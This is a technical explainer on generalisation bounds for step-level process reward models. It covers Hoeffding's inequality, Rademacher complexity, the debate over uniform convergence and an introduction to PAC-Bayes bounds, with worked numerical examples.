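# Generalisation bounds for step-level reward models: PAC-Bayes and Rademacher complexity

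## Step-level reward models and what a bound on their error says

A step-level reward model is a classifier that takes a problem, the solution so far and the next step, and scores whether that step is correct. Most of the literature calls it a process reward model, or PRM. Developers build these models to supervise large language models, which solve problems step by step and still make mistakes in the middle of otherwise plausible solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, to steer a search while a solution is still being written, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. The older alternative, an outcome reward model, gives the whole solution a single score.

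In all of these uses, the model scores steps that nobody has labelled. The developer knows the model's error rate on the labelled steps used in training and wants to know its error rate on new ones. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the error rate on new steps, based on the error rate on the training steps and some measure of how freely the model could be chosen during training.

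### From a language model to a step classifier

Nearly every step-level reward model is a converted language model. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its last layer, the language-modelling head, assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced that head with two linear layers that output one number. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the network on labelled steps, computing the loss only at the last token of each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the original head and trained the model to predict a label token straight after each step. The score is the probability of the "positive" label. This second design needs no change to the network and is still used. In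 *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, the input contains the goal, the initial information, the previous steps and the current step, and the output is one of two label words.

For a model with a scoring head, Zheng and colleagues write the score of step t as

r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_1, …, s_t)),

where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps up to and including the one under examination, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a label y_t of 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −y_t ln r_t − (1 − y_t) ln(1 − r_t). This quantity has no upper limit: it grows indefinitely as the score approaches certainty on the wrong side. That matters below, because the simplest bounds require a loss with a known maximum.

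Generative reward models write a critique of a step before scoring it. If they sample the critique at random, the same step can receive different scores, so one has to average over critiques to define the model's error.

### Where the labels come from

Human labellers are the most obvious source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues used them to build PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but misleading. For nearly all of the dataset, they stopped at the first negative step. Anyone training a two-way classifier on these labels has to decide whether neutral counts as correct.

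In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled solution steps without human labellers. For each step, they had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and compared the final answers with the known answer. Their "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, and their "soft" label is the share of continuations that do. They trained on hard labels, covering roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems and 270,000 solutions to competition problems. The method needs only a known final answer and a good deal of computing.

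The third source is formal verification. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had language models write solutions in a formal syntax and then ran software over every step: Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, and Isabelle, a theorem prover. Their method, FOVER, produced a training set of 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. (Zhang and colleagues also tried a strong language model as the labeller, a cheap option in wide use.)

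An example from Kamoi and colleagues shows what a label is. The premises are "if A then B", "if B then C", and "A". The task is to decide whether C follows. A language model might answer that it does, and give this argument:

- Step 1: A holds, and if A then B; therefore B.
- Step 2: B holds, and if A then B; therefore C.

Step 1 is correct, but Step 2 is wrong because the rule it cites leads to B, not C; the step needed "if B then C". Z3 tests a step by searching for a case in which everything the step relies on is true and its conclusion is false. It finds no such case for Step 1, but it finds one for Step 2, where B is true and C is false. The solution therefore yields two training examples, Step 1 with label 1 and Step 2 with label 0.

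The final answer is still right, because C does follow from the premises. An outcome reward model trained on final answers would count this solution as a success. Sampled continuations would probably also give Step 2 the label 1, since a continuation only has to end in "yes, C follows". So the label sources differ in accuracy, and to some extent in what they measure. A bound computed from one source's labels concerns agreement with that source, and a further argument is needed to relate it to whether the steps are correct.

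### Errors, gaps and samples

Let x now stand for a complete input (problem, solution so far, next step) and y for its label, with 1 for correct. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) codes an incorrect step as 1, so this convention is worth checking in each paper. A threshold, say ½, turns the score into a verdict h(x), which is also 0 or 1. The *loss* is the penalty for one verdict. The 0–1 loss is 0 if h(x) = y and 1 otherwise.

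The *training error* of a classifier h is its average loss on the n labelled steps of the training sample:

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ loss(h(x_i), y_i).

The *test error* R(h) is the expected loss on a new labelled step drawn from a stated probability distribution D. With 0–1 loss, it is the probability of a wrong verdict. The *generalisation gap* is R(h) − R̂(h), where R̂(h) is the training error. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that a classifier with a small gap can still be a bad one. A coin toss has a training error near 50% and a test error of 50%, so its gap is close to zero even though it is useless as a classifier.

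*Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantities for process reward models, but its loss is the absolute difference between score and label. The bounds that follow work with any loss that stays between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so these bounds normally apply to a different loss from the one minimised in training.

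The *hypothesis class* H is the set of all classifiers that training could have returned, given any possible sample. For a fine-tuned network, H contains one classifier for each setting of the weights that training could reach, including the one it reached on the actual sample.

All of this assumes that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution D and none carries information about any other. Two steps from the same solution are not independent, because they share a problem and part of a text. Song and colleagues assume i.i.d. sampling outright.

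A typical bound holds "with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample", where the probability refers to the random draw of the data. Suppose a thousand teams each draw their own sample from D and compute a bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of them will get a bound below the true test error, and no team can tell from its own data whether it is one of them. Once the sample and the model are fixed, the bound either holds or fails, so 95% is not the probability that a particular model's error is below its bound.

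### A classifier fixed in advance

The easiest case is a classifier h that somebody settled on before seeing the sample. Its n losses are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(h), and the training error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

P( R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, a trick that PAC-Bayes bounds reuse. Let Z_i be R(h) minus the loss on example i, so that each Z_i has mean zero and lies in an interval of length one. For any λ > 0, the Z_i add up to at least nt exactly when exp(λ ΣZ_i) is at least exp(λnt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−λnt) times the expected value of exp(λ ΣZ_i). That expected value is a product of n factors because the examples are independent, and this is the only step that uses independence. A standard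 lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8). The resulting bound, exp(−λnt + nλ²/8), is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the usable form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0 and the allowance is √(3.0/4,000), or about 0.027. A reward model that gets 240 of the 2,000 steps wrong has an observed error of 12% and a ceiling of 14.7%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, by lowering δ to 0.001, increases the allowance only to 0.042. With δ kept at 0.05, halving the allowance takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000.

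The size of the network appears nowhere in the formula. A model with seven billion weights gets the same allowance as one with seven.

Real reward models are trained on data, but they can be fixed before the data used to evaluate them is seen. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the inequality applies to a classifier trained on one sample and evaluated on another, independent one. The developer sets 2,000 labelled steps aside, trains on the rest, and uses the held-out steps once at the end. Anyone with labels to spare can do this, and the resulting certificate (a numerical ceiling on the test error of one trained model) is hard to improve on. The certificate is invalid if the developer also used the held-out steps to choose between training runs, because the classifier is then no longer independent of them.

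### Why the training sample is different

The same formula does not apply to the training error of the trained model, because training chose that model for its performance on the same steps. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem with a selector who asks many archers to shoot once each and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky, so the best shot is weak evidence of how well that archer will shoot next time. The archers represent the classifiers in the class, and the trial shots represent their predictions on the training steps.

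Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label steps by coin tosses made beforehand, so that every one has a test error of 50%. On 2,000 labelled steps, their training errors scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and the lowest is typically near 46.4%. Adding the allowance of 2.7 points gives an upper bound of 49.1% on that classifier's test error, below its true value of 50%. The bound should fail in at most one sample in twenty, the rate set by δ, but selecting the best of 1,000 candidates makes it fail in more than 99 samples out of 100.

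A more extreme classifier stores the training steps with their labels and labels all other steps by coin toss. Its training error is zero and the supposed bound on its test error is 2.7%, but its actual test error is 50%.

The proof fails because the selection looked at all the losses together, so the selected classifier's losses are no longer independent draws with mean R(h). *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the problem using each classifier's set of bad samples, on which its training error is misleadingly low. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that each of these sets is small, but the sets need not overlap, and together they may cover almost every sample that could be drawn. Training then tends to select a classifier for which the drawn sample is bad, because it favours low training error even when that error is misleading.

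If the class contains only M classifiers, all listed in advance, there is a simple repair. The probability that at least one of them strays by t or more is at most M times the limit for a single one, M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ) for every h in the class at once,

and therefore also for whichever one training picks. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes the ln M term as the price of learning which of M predictors is best. For the thousand coin-tossers the allowance rises from 0.027 to 0.050, and the ceiling for the luckiest becomes 51.4%, which is true.

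### The running example

Suppose a developer collects one solution to each of 10,000 problems, draws one step at random from each solution, has these steps labelled, and fine-tunes a reward model on them. The trained model gets 1,000 of the steps wrong, a training error of 10%. The developer wants an upper bound on the test error with δ = 0.05.

Taking one step per problem keeps the examples independent if the problems are drawn independently, but it discards most of the labels. PRM800K would shrink from 800,000 labels to about 12,000. The test error is then the probability that the model misclassifies a randomly drawn step from a new solution to a new problem. This definition gives each solution equal weight, so a step in a long solution counts for less than a step in a short one.

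If the model had been fixed in advance, the allowance would be √(3.0/20,000), about 0.012, and the ceiling would be 11.2%. If training had chosen among 1,000 classifiers listed in advance, the ceiling would be 12.2%. But fine-tuning chooses among far more, since seven billion weights at 16 bits each allow up to 2^(112 billion) settings. ln M is then about 78 billion and the allowance is roughly 1,970, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

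Counting every setting of the weights is too crude. Seldin observes that similar classifiers tend to look better than they really are on the same samples, so the richness of the class matters more than the number of classifiers in it. Rademacher complexity measures that richness by how well the class can fit random labels. PAC-Bayes bounds instead grow as training moves further from a distribution over classifiers chosen beforehand.

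## Rademacher complexity: how well the class can fit random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-matching classifier in a class fits random labels, on average. In the running example, this means replacing the label on each of the 10,000 steps with the result of a fair coin toss, so that the labels contain nothing to learn. If some classifier in the class still matches them well, a low training error on the real labels is weak evidence of learning, because the class could have matched almost any labels. The evidence is stronger if no classifier in the class does much better than chance on the coin tosses.

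### Definition and extremes

Let F be a class of real-valued functions and z_1, …, z_n a sample. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of F on that sample is

Rad̂(F) = E_ε [ sup_{f in F} (1/n) Σ ε_i f(z_i) ],

where the ε_i are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability ½, and sup (supremum) means the largest value that any f in the class reaches or approaches. Averaging this quantity over samples of size n from D gives the *expected* Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(F).

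We code verdicts and labels as +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. If the class contains a single classifier, each product ε_i h(x_i) averages to zero over the random signs, so the complexity is 0. If the class can produce every pattern of verdicts on the n steps, then for any draw of the random signs, some member matches all of them. The average product is then 1, and so is the complexity.

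A class of two classifiers, one that accepts every step and one that rejects every step, has a Rademacher complexity of about 0.008 on 10,000 steps, very close to the minimum of zero. It can fit coin-flip labels better than chance only through the slight imbalance between heads and tails.

A developer can estimate a lower bound on the complexity by fine-tuning a reward model on coin-toss labels. If the model disagrees with the coin tosses on a share e of the steps, the average product is 1 − 2e, so a training error of 30% implies a complexity of at least about 0.4. The true value may be higher because training may not find the classifier in the class that best fits the labels.

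### Proof of the bound

The theorem concerns losses, so let G be the *loss class*. For each classifier h in H, G contains the function that maps a labelled step z = (x, y) to the loss of h on that step, a number between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps.

Let Φ(S) be the largest gap R(h) − R̂(h) over all h in H, given the sample S. Whichever classifier training produces, its gap is at most Φ(S). This deals with the selection problem because Φ(S) does not depend on how training selects the classifier.

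**McDiarmid's inequality.** This inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent examples that no single example can move far. Replacing one example changes every training error by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ(S) by at most 1/n. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The second term is the allowance for a classifier fixed in advance. The first term, the average worst gap, contains everything that training adds to that allowance.

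**The ghost sample.** The test error R(h) refers to the unknown distribution D. Imagine a second sample S′ of n steps from D, which nobody ever collects, and let R̂′(h) be the average loss of h on it. Its expected value is R(h). Therefore

E Φ(S) ≤ E sup_h ( R̂′(h) − R̂(h) ),

with "≤" because the right-hand side picks h after seeing both samples, which can only help it find a larger difference.

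The difference R̂′(h) − R̂(h) is an average of n terms of the form g(z′_i) − g(z_i), where g is the loss of h. Swapping z_i and z′_i flips the sign of their term but doesn't change the expected supremum of the difference over h, because both examples come from D. We can therefore multiply each term by an independent random sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, without changing this expectation. Splitting the supremum into a part for S′ and a part for S then bounds the expectation of each part by Rad_n(G). This argument is called symmetrisation.

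Put together, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad_n(G) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for every h in H at once.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) states the theorem with these constants, citing a standard textbook. Other versions are looser. In *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025), which studies transformers on regression tasks, the last term is 4c√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) for a loss of at most c. For c = 1, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, that term is 0.118, compared with 0.012 in the formula above. A tenfold difference in one term can make a numerical bound useless, so the constants are worth checking.

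Rad_n(G) is unknown because it depends on the unknown distribution D. Applying McDiarmid's inequality again lets us replace it with the empirical complexity on the sample, but raises the last term to 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.041 in the running example.

For 0–1 loss the formula simplifies. With the ±1 coding, the loss is (1 − y h(x))/2. The constant ½ averages out against the random signs, and the product of a random sign with a fixed label is again a random sign. The loss class therefore has half the complexity of the class of verdicts, which cancels the factor 2:

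R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad_n(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1, and its bound is vacuous.

### From losses back to scores

A reward model outputs a number f(x), which the sigmoid turns into a score. The complexity of the class of functions f is usually much easier to work out than that of their losses. By the *contraction lemma*, if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in f(x), then the complexity of the loss class is at most L times that of the class of functions f.

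The proof replaces the losses one example at a time. Hold every sign fixed except the first, and average over its two values. The result is half the supremum, over pairs f and f′ from the class, of

A(f) + A(f′) + loss(f(x_1)) − loss(f′(x_1)),

where A collects the terms from the other examples. The difference between the two losses is at most L |f(x_1) − f′(x_1)|. The absolute value signs can go, because f and f′ can exchange roles without changing the rest. What remains is the expression one would have got with L f(x_1) in place of the loss. Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples gives the lemma.

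The 0–1 loss jumps from 1 to 0 as f(x) crosses zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The usual remedy is to use a *margin loss* instead. The margin of a step is y f(x), which is positive when the verdict is right and large when the model is also confident. The margin loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that, so L = 1/γ. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so any upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate.

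### A linear scoring head

Suppose the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear head. The frozen model maps each input x to a feature vector v(x) of length at most R, and the head computes f(x) = w·v(x), where the weight vector w has length at most B. Here R is a constant, distinct from the test error R(h).

For given signs, the best w points in the direction of the vector Σ ε_i v(x_i), so the supremum is B/n times the length of that vector. Its expected squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the v(x_i), because the cross terms contain products of independent signs and average to zero. That sum is at most nR², so the expected length is at most R√n. Hence

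Rad̂(F) ≤ BR/√n.

For B = 10, R = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.1. It doesn't depend on the number of features, so it is the same for a head on 4,096 features as for a head on 40.

With a margin of γ = 1, a correct step must score above 0.73, and an incorrect one below 0.27, to count as fully right. By the contraction lemma, the complexity term is 2 × 0.1/1 = 0.2. If the head gets 10% of the training steps wrong and another 5% right with a margin below 1, the training loss is at most 0.15 and the ceiling on the test error is 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.012, or 36.2%. Widening the margin to γ = 4 cuts the complexity term to 0.05, but more training steps count as failures. If 22% of training steps fall short of this margin, the ceiling is 28.2%. For comparison, a classifier fixed in advance with the same 10% error had a ceiling of 11.2%.

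Multiplying all the weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten, so only the ratio B/γ matters. The theorem requires the developer to fix this ratio before seeing the sample. To choose it afterwards, the developer can list, say, twenty candidate ratios in advance, apply the theorem to each with δ/20, and use whichever gives the best bound. This raises the last term from 0.012 to 0.017. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the general method, structural risk minimisation, in which training balances the error on the sample against the subclass's complexity penalty.

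A linear head therefore has a usable, if loose, guarantee when its features come from a network trained without the sample. Fine-tuning the whole network invalidates the guarantee, because the features then depend on the labels and the class contains far more than linear functions of a fixed v(x).

### Finite classes

For a class of M functions with values between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma states that

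Rad̂(F) ≤ √( 2 ln M / n ).

The argument resembles the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the expected maximum is at most the expected sum of M exponentials, one for each function. Each exponential has expectation at most exp(λ²/(2n)). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the expected maximum by (ln M)/λ + λ/(2n), which is smallest at λ = √(2n ln M).

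For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 steps, the lemma gives 0.037, and the ceiling in the running example becomes 14.9%. The simple repair by counting gave 12.2%, so the bound from random signs is slightly looser here. Its advantage is that M only has to be the number of different patterns of verdicts on the n steps in the sample, so even infinitely many classifiers count once if they agree on those steps.

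Even so, counting patterns is often too crude. There are 2^10,000, or about e^6,931, possible patterns of verdicts on 10,000 steps, and a linear head on 4,096 features can produce up to about e^6,760 of them. The lemma's bound is then about 1.16, which is above the trivial value of 1. The calculation with vector lengths gave 0.1 for scores from the same kind of head, because it accounts for the long weight vectors or tiny margins that most of those patterns need.

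One way to keep M manageable when using a whole language model as a step classifier is to fix the model's weights and choose only a text prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* applies the lemma to a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) used this way. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a prompt of at most L tokens, the complexity is at most √(2L ln(T+1)/n). For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000, this is 0.215 on 10,000 steps. With a training error of 10%, the ceiling is about 33%, or about 21% by direct counting. Both ceilings hold however many prompts the developer tries within the length limit.

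### Bounds for whole networks

For a network with all its weights in play, the natural plan is to repeat the linear calculation layer by layer. The best-known result of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their complexity term for a fully connected network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_d is

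(R / (γ√n)) × Π_k ‖W_k‖ × ( Σ_k ( ‖W_k − Z_k‖_{2,1} / ‖W_k‖ )^{2/3} )^{3/2}.

R is an upper bound on the length of the inputs, and ‖W_k‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which layer k can stretch a vector. Z_k is the layer's starting weight matrix, and the (2,1)-norm adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. The last factor grows as the weights move away from their starting values, somewhat like the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound.

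The number of weights does not appear explicitly, but the product of spectral norms can make the term very large. If each of 30 layers can double the length of a vector, the product is about a billion. With R = 1, γ = 10 and n = 10,000, the first two factors still multiply to about a million. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, which makes the last factor smaller. But to bring the whole term down to 0.1, the change in each layer, measured in the (2,1)-norm, would have to be less than a billionth of that layer's spectral norm.

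Later work adapts such bounds to transformers. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reports that a 2022 analysis made the dependence on input length only logarithmic, and that Trauger and Tewari removed it in 2024 by limiting a different norm. Input length matters for step-level reward models because the input to a late step includes the whole solution so far. The 2022 bound still contained factors that multiply from layer to layer. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) uses offset Rademacher complexity, a variant that subtracts a penalty for large function values inside the supremum. It bounds the excess risk, which is the amount by which the trained model's test error exceeds that of the best model in the class. This bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the faster rate does not reduce the norms that multiply it.

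*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls bounds based on Rademacher complexity, weight norms and spectral norms vacuous at practical scale.

### Networks do fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that vacuous bounds for ordinary networks have a more fundamental cause than clumsy proofs. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings.

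On CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on both true and random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy.

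Fitting random labels in this way almost directly measures Rademacher complexity. Zhang and colleagues used ten or more label categories, while the definition concerns two, but they expect the same behaviour with two and conclude that the function class has complexity close to 1. For 0–1 loss, the complexity term in the bound does not depend on the labels. It has to be large enough to cover the random-label case, where training error is zero and test error is at chance, so it is just as large when the labels are real and the network generalises well. The term therefore cannot explain why the network generalises in one case and not the other.

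The experiments give little support to the idea that regularisation (any device that discourages complicated solutions) shrinks the class. With random cropping of the images and weight decay, which penalises large weights, test accuracy on true labels was 89.05%, only 3.3 points higher than without them. With weight decay on, Inception still fitted random labels, but another network, AlexNet, failed to converge.

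Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 10,000 steps described by 4,096 features each, 24,096 weights are enough. A seven-billion-weight reward model has about 290,000 times as many. This result doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning would find the right weights, but the image experiments suggest that it could.

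### Shrinking the class as far as it will go

The experiments leave one escape open. Training on real labels may end up in a small corner of the class, where margins are wide and weights stay near their starting point, and a bound restricted to that corner could still be good. Norm-based bounds attempt exactly this. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested them and then went after the principle. (*Uniform convergence* means that training error and test error are close for all classifiers in a class at once, which is what the worst gap in the proof measures.)

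They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with training sets of different sizes. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell with sample size n, in proportion to n^−0.43. But the weights also moved further from their starting point, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew roughly like n^0.68. At these rates, four times as much data nearly halves the test error but multiplies the bound by about 2.6, so the bound fails to track the test error. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

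Their theoretical example is a linear classifier whose inputs each have two parts. The first is a signal, 2y**u**, where y is the label and **u** is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with a squared length of about 32, where D is much larger than n. Training starts from zero weights and adds each training input multiplied by its label.

The signal then contributes 4y to the output on every input. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32y more, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise vector. The total is about 36y, so the training error is zero. On a new input, the noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). For D = 1,024n this standard deviation is 1, and the test error is about 3 in 100,000.

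If we reverse the noise part of every training input and keep the signals and labels, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so each trained classifier has an ordinary sample on which it fails completely. A uniform guarantee may ignore a share δ of all samples, but it must ignore the same samples for every classifier, and δ is too small to cover the bad sample of each one. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the tightest two-sided uniform bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tiny actual error, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples.

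The formula for the linear head leads to the same conclusion. The weight vector is about 6√n long and the inputs are about 5.7 long, so BR/√n is about 34 for every sample size. Even with a margin of 36, the complexity term is 1.9.

In a more realistic experiment, a two-layer network was trained to tell apart points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when each training point was moved to the other sphere and relabelled to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

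### Replies, and the state of the debate

Critics object that the result is two-sided. On the reversed sample, the classifier looks much worse than it is, whereas a developer who wants a ceiling on test error worries about a classifier that looks better than it is. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) goes further, maintaining that no such result is possible in the one-sided case. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but the result still applies to Rademacher complexity because random signs are symmetric. Although the proof above needed only one side, the same complexity term limits the gap in both directions, so it has to be large if either gap is large. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also points to a 2020 construction in which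 learning succeeds although even one-sided uniform convergence fails.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* by bounding the trained classifier's error through a surrogate, a related classifier that fits the training data less closely and belongs to a class with a uniformly small generalisation gap. In the linear example, an obvious surrogate is the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's gap, and a separate argument must limit how much worse the trained classifier can be than the surrogate. Uniform convergence therefore still has a role, but the second argument requires knowing a good deal about the data and the training algorithm, and for a fine-tuned language model there is no simple way to tell which part of the weights is noise.

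There is also an apparent conflict with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for learning in binary classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the two are compatible because the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. A particular algorithm can do well on a particular distribution without such a guarantee.

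*Explaining generalization in deep learning* cautions that the result does not rule out that uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The result also does not affect the frozen-network case, where the developer can measure B, R and the margins to see whether the bound is informative.

In 2026 the dispute is largely about what should replace the classical explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that the classical theorems remain true but that deep networks do not meet their conditions. Many newer accounts hold that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, as the classical theorems link the simplicity of a class to a small generalisation gap. Norm-based bounds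 still rely on a class, which they single out using the norm of the trained model, and they are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

They also repeat an argument about noisy labels. If even the best possible classifier disagrees with a share q of the labels, a network that fits all its training labels has a gap of at least q, so any valid bound on the gap must also be at least q. Their conclusion that such bounds are vacuous is too strong in the sense of "vacuous" used here, because with 10% noise, an upper bound of 15% on the error rate would still be useful. However, nobody gets near 15% for a whole network with these methods.

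### A proved case for reward models

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a Rademacher bound for reward models when the language model changes after the labelling. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a single distribution, using the linear calculation. The reward model in the second paper predicts which of two responses a particular person prefers, so it judges whole responses rather than steps, but the same mathematics applies to steps.

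The data come from m raters drawn at random, each of whom compares k pairs of responses. Comparisons by the same rater are not independent, so Barreto and colleagues average the loss over each rater's k comparisons and treat the m averages as the independent examples. They assume logistic regression (a linear head followed by a sigmoid) on fixed embeddings of the user, the prompt and the responses. The embeddings have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most W. Since cross-entropy has no upper limit, they cap it and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.

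The proof then follows the route above: McDiarmid's inequality, a ghost sample, random signs, contraction and the linear calculation, with a complexity of at most W/√m. The result limits the excess risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the trained model exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

2W/√m + 3√( g/(2m) ) + (1/(3m)) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(V_1/k + V_2) ) ],

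where g = ln(6/δ), V_1 is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and V_2 is the variance between raters of their average loss.

For W = 10, 10,000 raters and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.2, the second 0.046 and the third at most 0.016, about 0.26 in all. With 100 raters, the most that Barreto and colleagues used in their experiments on the effect of rater numbers, the first term alone is 2. More comparisons per rater do not reduce this term, because k appears only next to V_1. Similarly, if problems took the place of raters, labelling more steps of the same solutions would leave the complexity term unchanged.

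The theorem also covers only part of the system that Barreto and colleagues built. It takes the embeddings as given, whereas their main training stage fine-tunes a two-billion-weight language model to learn the reward features. They then freeze the features and fit a linear combination of them for each new user.

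## PAC-Bayes: bounding error by the distance from prior to posterior

The complexity term in a Rademacher bound depends on the whole class of classifiers, whereas the one in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the result of training. Before looking at the sample, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over classifiers, the *prior*. Training produces a second distribution Q, the *posterior*. The bound grows with the KL divergence of Q from P, so it is tighter when training fits the labels without moving far from the prior.

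PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson gave a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems soon after. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* presents them as extending the counting argument for M classifiers to classes of any size.

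### An average over classifiers

The extension comes at a cost: the bound no longer concerns one classifier. It concerns the average test error of classifiers drawn from Q, and it uses their average training error:

R(Q) = E_{h∼Q} R(h),  R̂(Q) = E_{h∼Q} R̂(h).

The size of the class drops out, and in its place stands

KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q} ln( Q(h)/P(h) ).

The divergence is zero when Q and P are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives probability to classifiers that P rules out. If P is uniform over M classifiers and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln M, the same value as in the counting argument. If Q is instead the prior restricted to a region that holds a share s of the prior probability, the divergence is ln(1/s), which is only 13.8 for a region holding a millionth of the prior. So, unlike the counting argument, the divergence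 distinguishes a posterior spread over many classifiers that do about equally well from one that singles out a particular setting of the weights, and it is much smaller for the first.

R(Q) is the error rate of the *Gibbs classifier*, which draws a new classifier from Q for every step it judges. Hardly anyone deploys a reward model that way, but several methods turn a bound on R(Q) into a bound for a classifier that a developer would use.

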